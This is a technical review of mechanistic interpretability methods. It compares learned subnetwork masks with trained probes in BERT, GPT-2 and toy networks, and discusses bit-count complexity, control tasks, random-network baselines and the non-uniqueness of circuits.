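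On the trained model, the mask scores higher than the hidden layer on every task, by about 3 points on tagging and names, and 10 on parsing. The paper also says that the mask scores lower on random models, but it does so in only three of the six comparisons. The one large difference is for names on the fully reset model, where the mask scores 22 points lower. On tagging, the mask scores slightly higher on both random models.

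The gap between trained and random models is better evidence for the mask, because it is larger for the mask than for the hidden layer in all six comparisons. For parsing, resetting the layers lowers the score by 32.6 points for the mask and 22.6 for the hidden layer. Cao and colleagues report that this advantage holds at all but the strongest of their four sparsity penalties. However, it also fails for names at the second-strongest penalty, where resetting the layers lowers the score by 14.4 points for the mask and 15.5 for the hidden layer.

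Part of the mask's lead on the trained model may come from its access to the whole model. The hidden layer receives only the output of BERT's final layer, while a mask can delete most of the upper layers so that something close to an earlier layer's output reaches the head. Cao and colleagues count this access as a strength, but a probe could get some of the same benefit if it were tested on the embeddings and each of the 12 layers. Recording which of those 13 positions worked best would take less than four bits.

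The low score for names on random weights is also hard to interpret. F1 combines the share of names found with the share of marked names that are correct, and it is zero for a model that marks no correct names. A mask search that deletes useful activations can therefore score very low even if better masks exist, so the score may understate what a mask with 55,296 entries could do.

Tagging is a weak test of either method because a word's tag depends so much on the word itself. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, looked up each word's tag in a dictionary built from the training data and got 86% of English tags right. Both methods score close to that when BERT's layers are random but its word embeddings are intact. Parsing depends more on context, and randomizing the layers has a much larger effect on it.

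The positions of the kept weights are further evidence that the masks used what BERT had learned. In the trained model, the layers where masks kept weights depended on the task, and were lowest for tagging and highest for names. In the model with reset layers, the masks kept weights evenly across all layers.

### Accuracy against bits

Comparing two probes at one size each can mislead, because either might do better at another size. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto-optimal probes form the Pareto frontier.

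They argue that probing must consider both accuracy and simplicity. Under a weak assumption, BERT's activations for a sentence contain as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, so a powerful enough probe could recover the grammar whether or not BERT's processing was useful. But if only the simplest probes count, the best representation is often a plain code for each word's identity, without context. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, such codes and simple word vectors allowed more accurate tagging than BERT at every level of complexity, measured by the size of a linear probe's weights.

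Pimentel and colleagues got a more sensible ranking from a harder task, full dependency parsing. In English, the area under each representation's frontier was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for a set of word vectors without context, and 0.39 for random vectors.

Cao and colleagues adopted this kind of plot and measured complexity in bits. They varied how many weights each mask entry controls, from all the weights in one of BERT's 72 weight matrices to a single weight. They used nine block sizes for the mask and nine ranks, from 1 to 768, for the hidden layer. The mask takes one bit per entry. For the hidden layer, they drew one curve at 1 bit per parameter and another at 32.

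| Probe | Bits at 1 per parameter | Bits at 32 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Mask over matrices | 72 | – |
| Hidden layer, rank 1 | 1,536 | 49,152 |
| Hidden layer, rank 10 | 15,360 | 491,520 |
| Mask over neurons | 55,296 | – |
| Hidden layer, rank 768 | 1.2 million | 37.7 million |
| Mask over single weights | 42.5 million | – |

The figure of 42.5 million comes from counting all 72 matrices as 768 × 768. In standard BERT-base, two of the six matrices in each layer are four times that size, so a mask over every weight in these matrices would have about 85 million entries.

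The mask was more accurate than the hidden layer at every number of bits, even when each hidden-layer parameter was counted as only 1 bit. For tagging and parsing, a 72-bit mask already had high accuracy, while the hidden layer's accuracy dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits, which corresponds to a rank of about 13 at 1 bit per parameter.

### What the 72-bit result leaves out

The 72 bits don't include the weights in the output head, which has roughly 13,000 for tagging and can have many more for parsing. A parsing head that scores pairs of words without first shrinking their 768-dimensional vectors needs a 768 × 768 matrix, or 589,824 weights, for each type of score.

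Both methods train a head, but the head receives very different inputs in each, so leaving it out doesn't make the comparison fair. The 72-bit mask can keep all the matrices, which gives the head BERT's full final layer. The probe's low-rank hidden layer makes prediction harder for the head than having no hidden layer would.

The problem is clearest at rank 1, where $V^{\top}x$ is a single number $s$ and $UV^{\top}x$ is a fixed vector multiplied by $s$. LayerNorm divides that vector by its standard deviation, which cancels the size of $s$ and leaves only its sign. Unless $s$ is extremely close to zero, the head receives one of two possible inputs for each token, so it can predict at most two of the 17 tags. Deleting this hidden layer would save 1,536 bits and give the head all 768 numbers.

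The natural baseline is the head alone on the intact BERT, which takes zero bits by this count. Cao and colleagues report no score for it, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy at 72 bits comes from the choice of matrices and how much the head would have reached on its own. The sharp drop in the other curve is partly due to the narrow hidden layer, so it doesn't show that an added probe needs 20,000 bits to do well.

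### Mask entries and probe parameters

The comparison also depends on how many mask entries hold as much information as one probe parameter. A computer ordinarily uses up to 32 bits to store a number, but a probe parameter rarely needs that much precision. Cao and colleagues note that a parameter between $a$ and $b$, recorded in steps of $\epsilon$, takes $\log_2\frac{b-a}{\epsilon}$ bits. For example, a parameter between −1 and 1, recorded in steps of 0.01, takes 7.6 bits.

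Another approach is to compare how many random labels each kind of parameter can store. According to *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016), a single unit with unrestricted real weights can fit about 2 random labels per weight. *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights* gives 0.59 per weight for a unit whose weights can only be 0 or 1, which is the closest case to a mask. By this measure, one real weight has the capacity of about 3.4 mask entries. Morris and colleagues measured 3.6 bits per parameter in language models, which suggests a similar ratio if a mask entry stores at most one bit.

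Both figures are far below 32, so the 32-bit curve greatly overstates what the hidden layer can store. But Cao and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on that curve, because the mask was also ahead at 1 bit per parameter, a rate that favours the hidden layer.

The ratio matters more for the general claim that masks have less room to learn than probes. At 0.59 labels per entry, the neuron mask could store about 33,000 random labels, far fewer than the 2.4 million that the full-rank hidden layer could store at 2 per parameter. But a mask over 42.5 million single weights could store about 25 million, ten times as many as the hidden layer. These figures are rough because the estimates come from a single unit with random inputs and BERT has many layers. Still, they show that a mask's advantage in simplicity depends on its granularity.

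Other definitions of capacity give other ratios. The VC dimension of a unit is the size of the largest set of inputs that it can label in every possible way. *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights* shows that a unit with $N$ weights of +1 or −1 and an adjustable threshold has a VC dimension of $N+1$, the same as with real weights. By this measure, a binary weight adds as much capacity as a real one, because the VC dimension depends on the inputs that suit the unit best instead of typical ones.

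Someone could pick a parameter code that favours one type of probe, so Pimentel and colleagues suggest a measure that needs no code. They propose training the probe on shuffled labels and recording its accuracy on those same examples. A probe that fits shuffled labels well can memorise a lot. This test would suit a comparison between masks and hidden layers because it applies to both in the same way and includes whatever the head can memorise.

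### Circuit probing

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, used masks without a trained output head. They wanted to know whether a network computes a particular intermediate variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Their method, circuit probing, works as follows:

1. Choose one attention block or multilayer perceptron, and put a mask over its neurons.
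2. Train the mask so that the block's outputs are similar for inputs with the same value of the variable and different for inputs with different values. A sparsity penalty favours small masks.
3. Pick one random example for each value of the variable, and record the masked block's output.
4. Classify each test input by the recorded output closest to its own.
5. Delete the selected neurons from the full network and see how its behaviour changes.

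The first experiments used small transformers trained on arithmetic, where the researchers could work out which variables the network needed. One network computed the remainder when $a^2 - b^2$ is divided by 113. It could have done this by squaring both numbers or by multiplying $a+b$ by $a-b$. Circuit probing recovered $a^2$ and $-b^2$ with 99% accuracy. It reached only 1% for $a+b$ and $a-b$, and training returned an empty mask. Results from linear and nonlinear probes agreed with these.

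The methods gave different results for a network trained on two tasks, each of which used two of three input numbers and ignored the third. A nonlinear probe with a hidden layer of 256 units could decode a remainder of the ignored number, but the mask and a linear probe could not. The nonlinear probe showed that this information was available, although the task did not require it.

In another case, even a linear probe decoded a variable the network did not need. The network computed $a^2 + b$, again as a remainder after dividing by 113, which does not require $b^2$. Both linear and nonlinear probes decoded $b^2$ with 100% accuracy, while the mask reached 54.9%.

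Chance accuracy for the mask is about 50%. Each nonzero remainder of $b^2$ comes from exactly two values of $b$, and the classifier is given only one of them as an example. If the block's output merely identifies $b$, the classifier gets that value right and the other wrong. A linear probe can do better without any squaring. $b$ has 113 possible values and the network's activations have 128 dimensions, so each value can have its own independent direction. The probe can then assign any label to any value, like a lookup table.

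The comparison isn't entirely even, because the mask's classifier is stricter than the trained probes. It can't learn that two different outputs belong to the same class. To check whether the training objective explained the masks' success, Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe with the masks' objective and classifier. The probe generally did poorly, even on variables the network needed. The objective alone therefore doesn't explain why the masks found $a^2$, but the strict classifier may explain much of their low score on $b^2$.

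The deletion test could also mislead if used alone. Deleting the neurons selected for $b^2$ destroyed the network's accuracy, although those neurons didn't compute $b^2$. The classifier's low score is a reason not to interpret them as a circuit for $b^2$.

In GPT-2 Small, Lepori and colleagues looked for neurons that track whether a subject is singular or plural. They trained masks on 2,000 sentence beginnings such as "the farmers that the taxi driver admires". Deleting the neurons selected in one middle attention block made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while deleting random sets of the same size did not. A linear probe could decode the subject's number at almost every layer, so it did not indicate where the model used that information. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, deleting the selected neurons had no comparable effect in any block for this task.

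They say that circuit probing can provide evidence that a real model performs a computation but can't yet show that it doesn't. A search may miss a computation that spans several blocks or that the network carries out in more than one place.

### Removing the output head

Circuit probing still needs labels for a variable the researcher has chosen. Conmy and colleagues made three main changes to subnetwork probing so that it would explain the model's own outputs and they could compare it with ACDC.

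They removed the trained head and let the network's original output layer produce the answers. This makes the bit count much more informative, because the mask entries are then the only thing training adjusts. (Their appendix describes Cao and colleagues' head as trained after the mask, but the original method trained the two together, as the documentation for the software toolkit NeuroSurgeon also says.)

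Cao and colleagues trained on human-supplied labels, such as parts of speech. Conmy and colleagues also changed this target, usually training the masked network to match the full model's output probabilities. The search is therefore used to find the parts needed to preserve an existing behaviour, and no longer tests whether the network contains a property that it never outputs.

Finally, Conmy and colleagues replaced switched-off activations with values from an altered input instead of deleting weights. This had a large effect on agreement with circuits that researchers had found by hand, scored from 0 to 1, where random guessing would give about 0.5. For edges, subnetwork probing scored 0.82 with altered inputs and 0.49 with activations set to zero on the name task. The corresponding scores were 0.81 and 0.16 on completing a year with a larger number, and 0.94 and 0.43 on completing Python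 documentation.

The low scores don't prove that the zero-ablation circuits were constructed. The hand-found circuits may contain mistakes, and the researchers who found them did not use zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues also interpolated pessimistically between the few circuits they had when drawing the curves behind the scores, which can push a score below 0.5.

### Later versions and uses

Most later circuit searches follow this version without a probe. The function on the AutoCircuit page *Subnetwork probing* also matches the full model's outputs by default. It returns a ranking of all edges instead of a finished mask, so the researcher can choose the circuit's size afterwards. Choosing the size adds at most 15 bits for GPT-2 Small, provided the researcher reports the circuit by its size and doesn't pick edges by hand.

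Gao and colleagues also trained masks without an added head. They compared these masks with a less compute-intensive method that ranks units by estimated effect on the task and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Learned masks gave much smaller circuits at every target error. Training could have removed more unnecessary units. But it also evaluates units in combination, so it could have partly constructed the smaller circuits rather than found them.

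Kumon and Yanaka relied on the finding that masks have low complexity, but it may not apply to their own masks, which kept roughly 50% to 70% of the weights in most layers. At those densities, the code by count takes 0.88 to 1 bit per entry, so sparsity hardly shortens it. On a task of translating sentences into logical formulas, masking raised accuracy from 55.3% to 91.2% when a phrase such as "in the room" described an indirect object, and from 0.1% to 12.4% when it described a subject.

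*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) supports the original worry about hidden layers. It tested nonlinear probes on six language models. On a task about the colours of objects, the probes' top ten predictions included the right answer in 82% to 88% of cases. Probes trained on control labels scored even higher in all six models. The task had only about eight colours, so ten predictions could include all of them, and a probe could succeed by learning which words were possible answers.

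*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that the same accuracy can be different evidence depending on how complex a decoder is needed to reach it. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes where possible, comparing results with those from random representations, and being cautious when only a nonlinear probe succeeds. For a mask with a trained head, following this advice would mean reporting the head's score on the intact model, the total number of trained parameters, and the score from running the same search on random weights.

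## Control runs on untrained networks and arbitrary labels

Bit counts only set an upper limit on what a mask search can build. Researchers can measure what it builds in practice by repeating the search where the network has no learned solution to find. Running it on an untrained network shows whether the original result depended on training, and running it on the trained network with arbitrary labels shows how much the mask can memorise.

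### The same search on random weights

Lepori and colleagues trained masks for one half of a two-part rule. To check these masks, they replaced each trained ResNet50 image network and each trained BERT-Small with a randomly initialised one and repeated mask training with the same settings.

The masked random networks still did better on test examples that depended on the part of the rule their masks were trained for than on examples that depended on the other part. Lepori and colleagues had treated this gap in trained networks as evidence that the network computes the two parts separately. A random network has learned neither part, so the mask search must have created the gap, as it does with supermasks.

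The other evidence came from the inverse-mask test. This test deletes the mask's weights from the full network, which should mainly reduce accuracy on the part the mask was trained for. In random ResNet50 networks, accuracy on both parts fell to chance. In random BERT-Small networks, the remaining weights often did well on the part the mask was trained for and badly on the other part, the reverse of the expected pattern.

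The table shows where the gap between the two sets of test examples differed significantly between trained and random networks, at the 5% level.

| Network and rule | Part masked for | Only the mask's weights kept | Mask's weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, inside and touching | inside | no | no |
| ResNet50, inside and touching | touching | no | no |
| ResNet50, inside and number of shapes | inside | no | yes |
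| ResNet50, inside and number of shapes | number | no | yes |
| ResNet50, touching and number of shapes | touching | no | yes |
| ResNet50, touching and number of shapes | number | no | no |
| BERT-Small, subject and verb | subject | yes | yes |
| BERT-Small, subject and verb | verb | yes | yes |
| BERT-Small, noun and pronoun | pronoun | yes | yes |
| BERT-Small, noun and pronoun | noun | no | yes |

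Keeping only the mask's weights distinguished trained networks from random ones in three of ten cases, while deleting those weights (the inverse-mask test) did so in seven. A mask's success at its task is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the inverse-mask test strengthens it considerably. Neither test distinguished trained from random networks for either part of the inside-and-touching rule, or for number in the touching-and-number rule. These comparisons used only three networks per task, and one of those trained on the inside-and-touching rule reached only 75.9% accuracy, so the tests could have missed small differences.

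The ResNet50 deletions are less informative than they look. A random network has no learned ability to retain, so a fall to chance on both parts is expected. The gap is then zero, so comparing a trained network with a random one is the same as comparing it with zero. The three cases that failed are the three in which the trained networks showed no significant gap after deletion.

A significant difference from random networks can also mislead. For the verb part of the subject-verb rule, deleting the mask's weights from the trained networks left no significant gap between the two sets of test examples. The trained networks still differed strongly from the random ones, because the gap in the random networks was in the opposite direction to the one expected. A report should therefore give the size and direction of the effect in both kinds of network, as well as the significance of the difference.

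### What deletion can show

An inverse-mask test is useful partly because most searches don't train for it. Exceptions include DiscoGP and *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023), which searches for weights whose removal suppresses a chosen set of facts while the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same. When the training objective includes deletion, the search may have constructed the damage too, so only the effects of deletion on new examples or other tasks count as independent evidence.

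The damage caused by a deletion also needs a comparison, because deleting almost anything from some layers hurts a network. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* compares its masks with random masks that remove the same share of weights from each module. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) compared selected attention heads with other heads from the same layer. In a 51-million-parameter model, deleting four selected heads in the first layer lowered accuracy at recalling a code word from about 96% to 20%, while deleting four other heads in that layer had no effect. Xu selected the heads by their activity and attention patterns instead of training a mask, but the same comparison works for masks.

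*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in four language models. Accuracy was between 2% and 11% after removing the top-20 circuit, and between 80% and 97% after the comparison removals the paper lists.

Random sets of units are an easy baseline to beat, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit outranks all 100. Any competent search should beat this baseline, whether it discovers a mechanism or constructs one, because it picks units for their effect, unlike a random draw. In GPT-2 Small, only about one in 60 million random three-edge masks forms a chain from input to output.

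A harder baseline is a mask trained for a variable the network doesn't compute. In the circuit probing experiments by Lepori and colleagues, deleting the neurons selected for the unused variable $b^2$ also did severe damage.

Deleting neurons gives better evidence when researchers predict what should survive as well as what should be damaged. In another of these experiments, a network learned two arithmetic tasks that shared one intermediate variable. Each task also needed a variable of its own. Deleting the neurons found for the shared variable destroyed both tasks. Deleting those found for one task's own variable destroyed that task but left some accuracy on the other. If those neurons had merely been important in general, deleting them should have hurt both tasks.

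If the inverse mask does little damage, that doesn't prove the mask constructed the mechanism either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the "hydra effect", in which deleting an important component changes little because other components compensate. A mask could therefore isolate a mechanism the network uses and still fail the inverse-mask test.

### Control tasks and selectivity

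Untrained networks show what a search can do without learned parts, but not what it could memorise using the trained network. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this kind of memorisation in probes.

A control task keeps the inputs and possible answers of a real task but assigns the answers arbitrarily. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags, and used that tag for the word in every sentence. A probe can give the right answer only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

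The same idea works when the answer is a position in the sentence. For predicting which word another word depends on, the control task randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: always point to itself, the first word or the last word.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives the results for probes on the first layer of ELMo.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
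|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On the real tags, the linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units were almost equally accurate. The control task shows that the larger probe could have reached much of its accuracy by memorising words.

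Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, barely changed the larger tagging probe's selectivity, which was 4.1 with 40% dropout. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Since dropout is a standard restraint on probes and did not work here, researchers who rely on a sparsity penalty to stop a mask from memorising should check the penalty's effect in the same way.

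Control tasks can also reveal differences that comparing accuracy with an untrained baseline misses. A linear probe tagged 96.6% of words correctly from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings. Selectivity differed much more, at 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, so the probe on the untrained network could rely more on recognising individual words.

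*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that choosing probes for high selectivity just favours probes that memorise poorly, even if a better memoriser would extract more of what the network contains. The same objection applies to masks. A mask over heads would probably be more selective than one over edges, but it would describe the mechanism less well if the mechanism depends on particular edges. Selectivity is therefore better for interpreting a mask's accuracy than for choosing its granularity.

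### A control task for masks

Researchers still use control tasks for probes, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but no published study appears to have trained circuit masks on them. The closest example is the nonsense task with "is" and "when", whose answers are arbitrary but follow a distinction the network already makes.

Hewitt and Liang's procedure needs only small changes for a mask:

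1. Pick the words that will determine the answer. In the sentences about John and Mary, these could be the objects, such as "flowers".
2. Toss a coin for each object to decide whether the right answer is the first name in the sentence or the second. Keep that assignment in every prompt.
3. Make sure the test prompts are new but reuse objects from the training prompts. If 90% of test prompts contain a familiar object, the best expected accuracy is 95%, because the mask can only guess on the rest.
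4. Repeat the search with the same units, ablation, penalty, number of examples and stopping rule, and compare masks of equal length.
5. Repeat with several sets of coin tosses, and report the average selectivity and its spread.

A mask search on a control task has to train on the arbitrary labels, because the intact network's predictions don't contain them. To use a control task with Edge Pruning or a similar method, a researcher would have to train on labels for both the real task and the control.

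Labeling 500 objects by coin toss produces 500 random bits. The $2^{N-n}$ bound already rules out a perfect score for a mask over GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. An edge mask of 7,000 bits has enough capacity to encode all 500 labels, and the control run would show whether gradient descent can use that capacity.

If a separate coin toss set the label for every prompt, the labels of new prompts would be unpredictable, so only training accuracy would be informative. Hewitt and Liang prefer a fixed label for each word because a probe can learn these labels and apply them to new sentences.

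The trained network's existing bias complicates the comparison. GPT-2 Small already gives a higher probability to the name that appears only once, but the control task's random labels make the other name correct about half the time. The mask therefore has to counteract this bias as well as encode the labels. A low control score might reflect the difficulty of counteracting the bias, which would make the mask look more selective than it is.

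Neutral answer words would reduce this problem, because a particular name should have little effect on which word the network outputs before masking. A researcher could train one mask to output "is" or "when" according to a name's usual gender, as in the nonsense task, and another to output them according to a coin toss for each name. If the coin-toss mask needed far more than the roughly 30 units of the gender mask, or failed, the search would seem to depend on the network's existing representation of gender rather than on storing a list of answers.

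### Running both controls together

Control tasks assume that the network can't help with arbitrary answers. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (*Probing via Prompting*, 2022) tested this assumption on GPT-2 Small by combining both controls. They compared two probes against a trained prefix, which consists of learned vectors placed before the text to steer the frozen network towards the answer. They trained all three on real and arbitrary part-of-speech tags, using the network with both trained and random weights.

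| Method | Trained weights, real tags | Trained weights, arbitrary tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Always giving the most common tag would score 12.6% on the real tags and 6.6% on the arbitrary ones.

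In both controls, the linear probe seems less able to learn the task by itself than the probe with hidden layers, but the results for the prefix conflict. On random weights, the prefix learned almost nothing beyond the most common tag, so it seems the least able to learn the task by itself. On trained weights, it learned arbitrary tags best of the three, so it had the lowest selectivity. Every method was less accurate on arbitrary tags when the weights were random, which shows that the trained network helps with memorising, perhaps because it makes individual words easy to recognise.

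A mask resembles the prefix more than the probes, because it also works through the frozen network's own layers. It could fail on random weights and still build new behaviours well from trained parts. An untrained control can't rule this out, since it removes the useful parts along with any real mechanism. So a mask that far outperforms its untrained control still needs a control with arbitrary labels.

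### Which untrained network to use

Several choices can make an untrained control too easy to beat, and a researcher who chooses carelessly will credit the mask with too much.

A control run can reset the whole network to test whether any training mattered, or keep the trained token embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, and reset only the layers above them to test whether training those layers mattered. The two controls can give very different results, as they did for recognising names in Cao and colleagues' reset models.

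*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in a small language model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. After the embeddings passed through random layers, the activations explained about 38%, and the trained layers did only slightly better than that baseline. If the control network had random embeddings as well as random layers, the comparison would also have attributed the information in the embeddings to the trained layers.

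If a mask has no added output head and the layer that turns activations into token scores is random, the mask has to connect an input name to an unrelated direction in the output. When a claim concerns only the layers in between, the input and output layers should therefore stay trained.

Weights at the original initialisation usually differ in scale from the trained weights. If they are too small, the network's outputs may be too weak for any mask to work well, a problem that LoRA adapters on a random model also had at first. A poor result would then reflect the scale of the weights instead of the absence of learned structure.

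Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used sparse autoencoders to compare several kinds of random network. In one, they redrew every weight matrix at random with the mean and variance of the trained matrix. In another, they used the model's weights from before training. The redrawn networks resembled the trained one more closely than the network from before training did, by standard measures of autoencoder quality. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because redrawing preserves the size of the trained weights.

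Another option is to shuffle the trained weights within each matrix, which changes their arrangement but keeps every value, including rare large weights that a redraw from a normal distribution would lose. Shuffling and matched redrawing both retain some information from training, the typical size of weights in each layer, so they make it harder for the trained network to stand out from the control.

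**Partly trained networks.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests resetting a single block of layers, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. A checkpoint from just before the behaviour appears would be an especially demanding control, because the network would have useful learned parts but not the behaviour. That checkpoint may have to come very early. In three models with about a billion active parameters, Xu found that the attention heads for repeating earlier sequences formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training.

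Lepori and colleagues chose their mask-search settings on the trained networks, partly based on the results of the inverse-mask test, and reused them on the random networks. They then reran the search three times and scored it on separate test examples, which removes most of the benefit of a lucky run. But the settings still suited the trained networks, and a random network might need a different learning rate or starting score, or a mask that covers more layers. Reusing the settings keeps the procedure constant, but retuning is better for supporting a claim that a random network can't do something, because it gives that network the same chance to succeed.

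Masks of different lengths aren't comparable, even if the same settings produced them. Among Lepori and colleagues' masks for trained ResNet50 networks, the smallest keeps 94,253 of 26.5 million weights and takes about 900,000 bits to describe. The largest keeps 8.2 million of 19.4 million and takes about 19 million bits. Lepori and colleagues don't report the sizes of the masks for random networks. If those masks were much larger, the random networks needed more selection to reach the same result, and deleting so many weights could by itself explain the fall to chance.

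Comparing the two networks only at the trained mask's size can be unfair to the random one, because random networks tend to do best when a mask keeps about half the weights. A mask that keeps 1% of a random network may fail where one that keeps 50% would succeed. The most informative comparison plots accuracy against mask length for both networks, which shows how many extra bits the mask needs when training hasn't supplied useful parts.

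### Untrained controls in recent work

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on $B$ random networks and counting how many do at least as well as the trained one. If $r$ of them do, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+r}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. Each random network needs its own mask search. Lepori and colleagues' masks took about one GPU-hour each, so 20 controls with fixed settings would take about 20 GPU-hours, and repeating their search over 24 settings for each control would take about 480.

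The paper applied this test to probes, using 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for whether a film review is positive did better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random versions only at the middle layers.

Other methods pass such a control more easily. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) detects concepts from whether each activation is positive or negative. Its method detected nearly all of 175 concepts in trained language models, but only 0, 0 and 11 in three random models.

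Controls on untrained networks are still uncommon in circuit discovery. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Méloux and colleagues (2025), who exhaustively searched toy networks and found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks. For learned masks, the 2026 experiments on speech encoders include a random encoder, and Conmy and colleagues used reset networks earlier.

Most of the recent circuit studies described here instead compare a circuit with other parts of the same trained network, though their wording can make this hard to see. For example, an appendix to *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* is headed "Comparison with random initializations", but these are three starting seeds for the search, which runs on trained weights each time.

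## When many different masks give the same behaviour

Control runs change the network or the labels, but a researcher can also keep both fixed and repeat the search with a new random seed. The second search often finds a different mask that performs just as well. This changes the estimate of how many bits the search contributed, and it weakens the claim that any one mask is the mechanism.

### The fraction of masks that work

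Suppose a fraction $f$ of all available masks performs the task. A sender and receiver can generate the same long list of random masks from a shared seed, and the sender then only has to transmit the position of the first mask that works. That position is $1/f$ on average, so naming it takes about

$$-\log_2 f \ \text{bits}$$

plus one or two more because the receiver doesn't know in advance how long the number will be. If a single mask out of $2^N$ works, this comes to $N$ bits, the same as the uniform code. If a quarter of them work, two bits are enough, however long the masks are.

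Any further bits in a mask only distinguish it from the other masks that work. They reflect incidental details of the search, such as its random seed, and carry no information about the task.

We can count every mask of a small network for XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network has four hidden neurons and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is above 0.5.

| Hidden neuron | Active when | Meaning for inputs of 0 or 1 | Output weight |
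|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $x_1 - x_2 > 0.5$ | only $x_1$ is on | +1 |
| $h_2$ | $x_2 - x_1 > 0.5$ | only $x_2$ is on | +1 |
| $h_3$ | $x_1 + x_2 > 0.5$ | at least one is on | +1 |
| $h_4$ | $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$ | both are on | −1 |

The intact network gets all four inputs right. With zero ablation, so do six of the 16 masks over its hidden neurons. Narrowing the 16 masks to these six takes 1.4 bits, whereas specifying a single mask takes 4. Of the two smallest masks that work, one keeps only $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the other keeps only $h_3$ and $h_4$. They are equally accurate and equally sparse, so neither criterion favours one over the other. The intact network uses neurons from both pairs, since $h_3$ is active together with $h_1$ or $h_2$ whenever the output is 1. Each mask therefore finds a mechanism in the network, but not the only one.

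A mask over the 12 individual weights has 4,096 settings, of which 113 work, so specifying a working one takes 5.2 bits. Many of the 113 differ only in weights attached to silent neurons. Ignoring those differences leaves 12 circuits, and in six of them some hidden neuron responds to $x_1$ alone or $x_2$ alone, which it never does in the intact network. The masks for one behaviour can therefore include both discoveries and constructions, and $f$ doesn't distinguish between them.

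Testing on more inputs doesn't always single out one mask either. For inputs of 0.6 and 0.3, the mask with $h_3$ and $h_4$ agrees with the intact network and the mask with $h_1$ and $h_2$ doesn't. For inputs of 2 and 1, it is the other way round.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that in the trained toy models Méloux and colleagues searched, several circuits met the usual criteria, as did several interpretations of those circuits.

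### Two masks for the name task

Chen and colleagues looked for different masks that give the same behaviour in GPT-2 Small. They used DiscoGP with a mask over edges only and set deleted edges to zero. After finding one mask, they searched again with an extra penalty for keeping edges that an earlier mask had kept.

On the task of choosing the right name, this produced one mask with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both gave the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in at least one of them. This percentage is the overlap figure used below.

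Two random masks of these sizes would share about

$$\frac{1{,}158 \times 1{,}289}{32{,}491} \approx 46 \ \text{edges}$$

The observed overlap is small, but it is twice the chance figure, and random masks would almost never share as many as 96 edges. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call the overlap close to chance. The penalty also accounts for much of the difference between the masks, as a pair of runs without it shows.

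| Search | Edges in each mask | Shared | Expected by chance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 46 | 4.1% |
| New random seed only | 897 and 971 | 292 | 27 | 18.5% |

Two ordinary runs therefore agree on about a third of their edges. Using the penalty shows that very different masks exist, but it does not show that a search would usually find them.

The pattern holds for other tasks. On eight further datasets, covering grammar and Python documentation, overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0% with the penalty and between 19.7% and 26.4% without it. The masks differ much less in which components they use, so they mostly connect the same components in different ways. For the name task, the two masks keep 67.7% and 73.0% of the components, with an overlap of 64.2%, compared with about 54% expected by chance.

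Chen and colleagues conclude that the alternative circuits are all present and active when the model runs normally. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the masks exist. Deleting the first mask's edges from the intact model lowers its accuracy to 46.2%, even though 1,193 of the second mask's 1,289 edges remain. In the XOR network, by contrast, deleting one pair of neurons leaves the other pair working.

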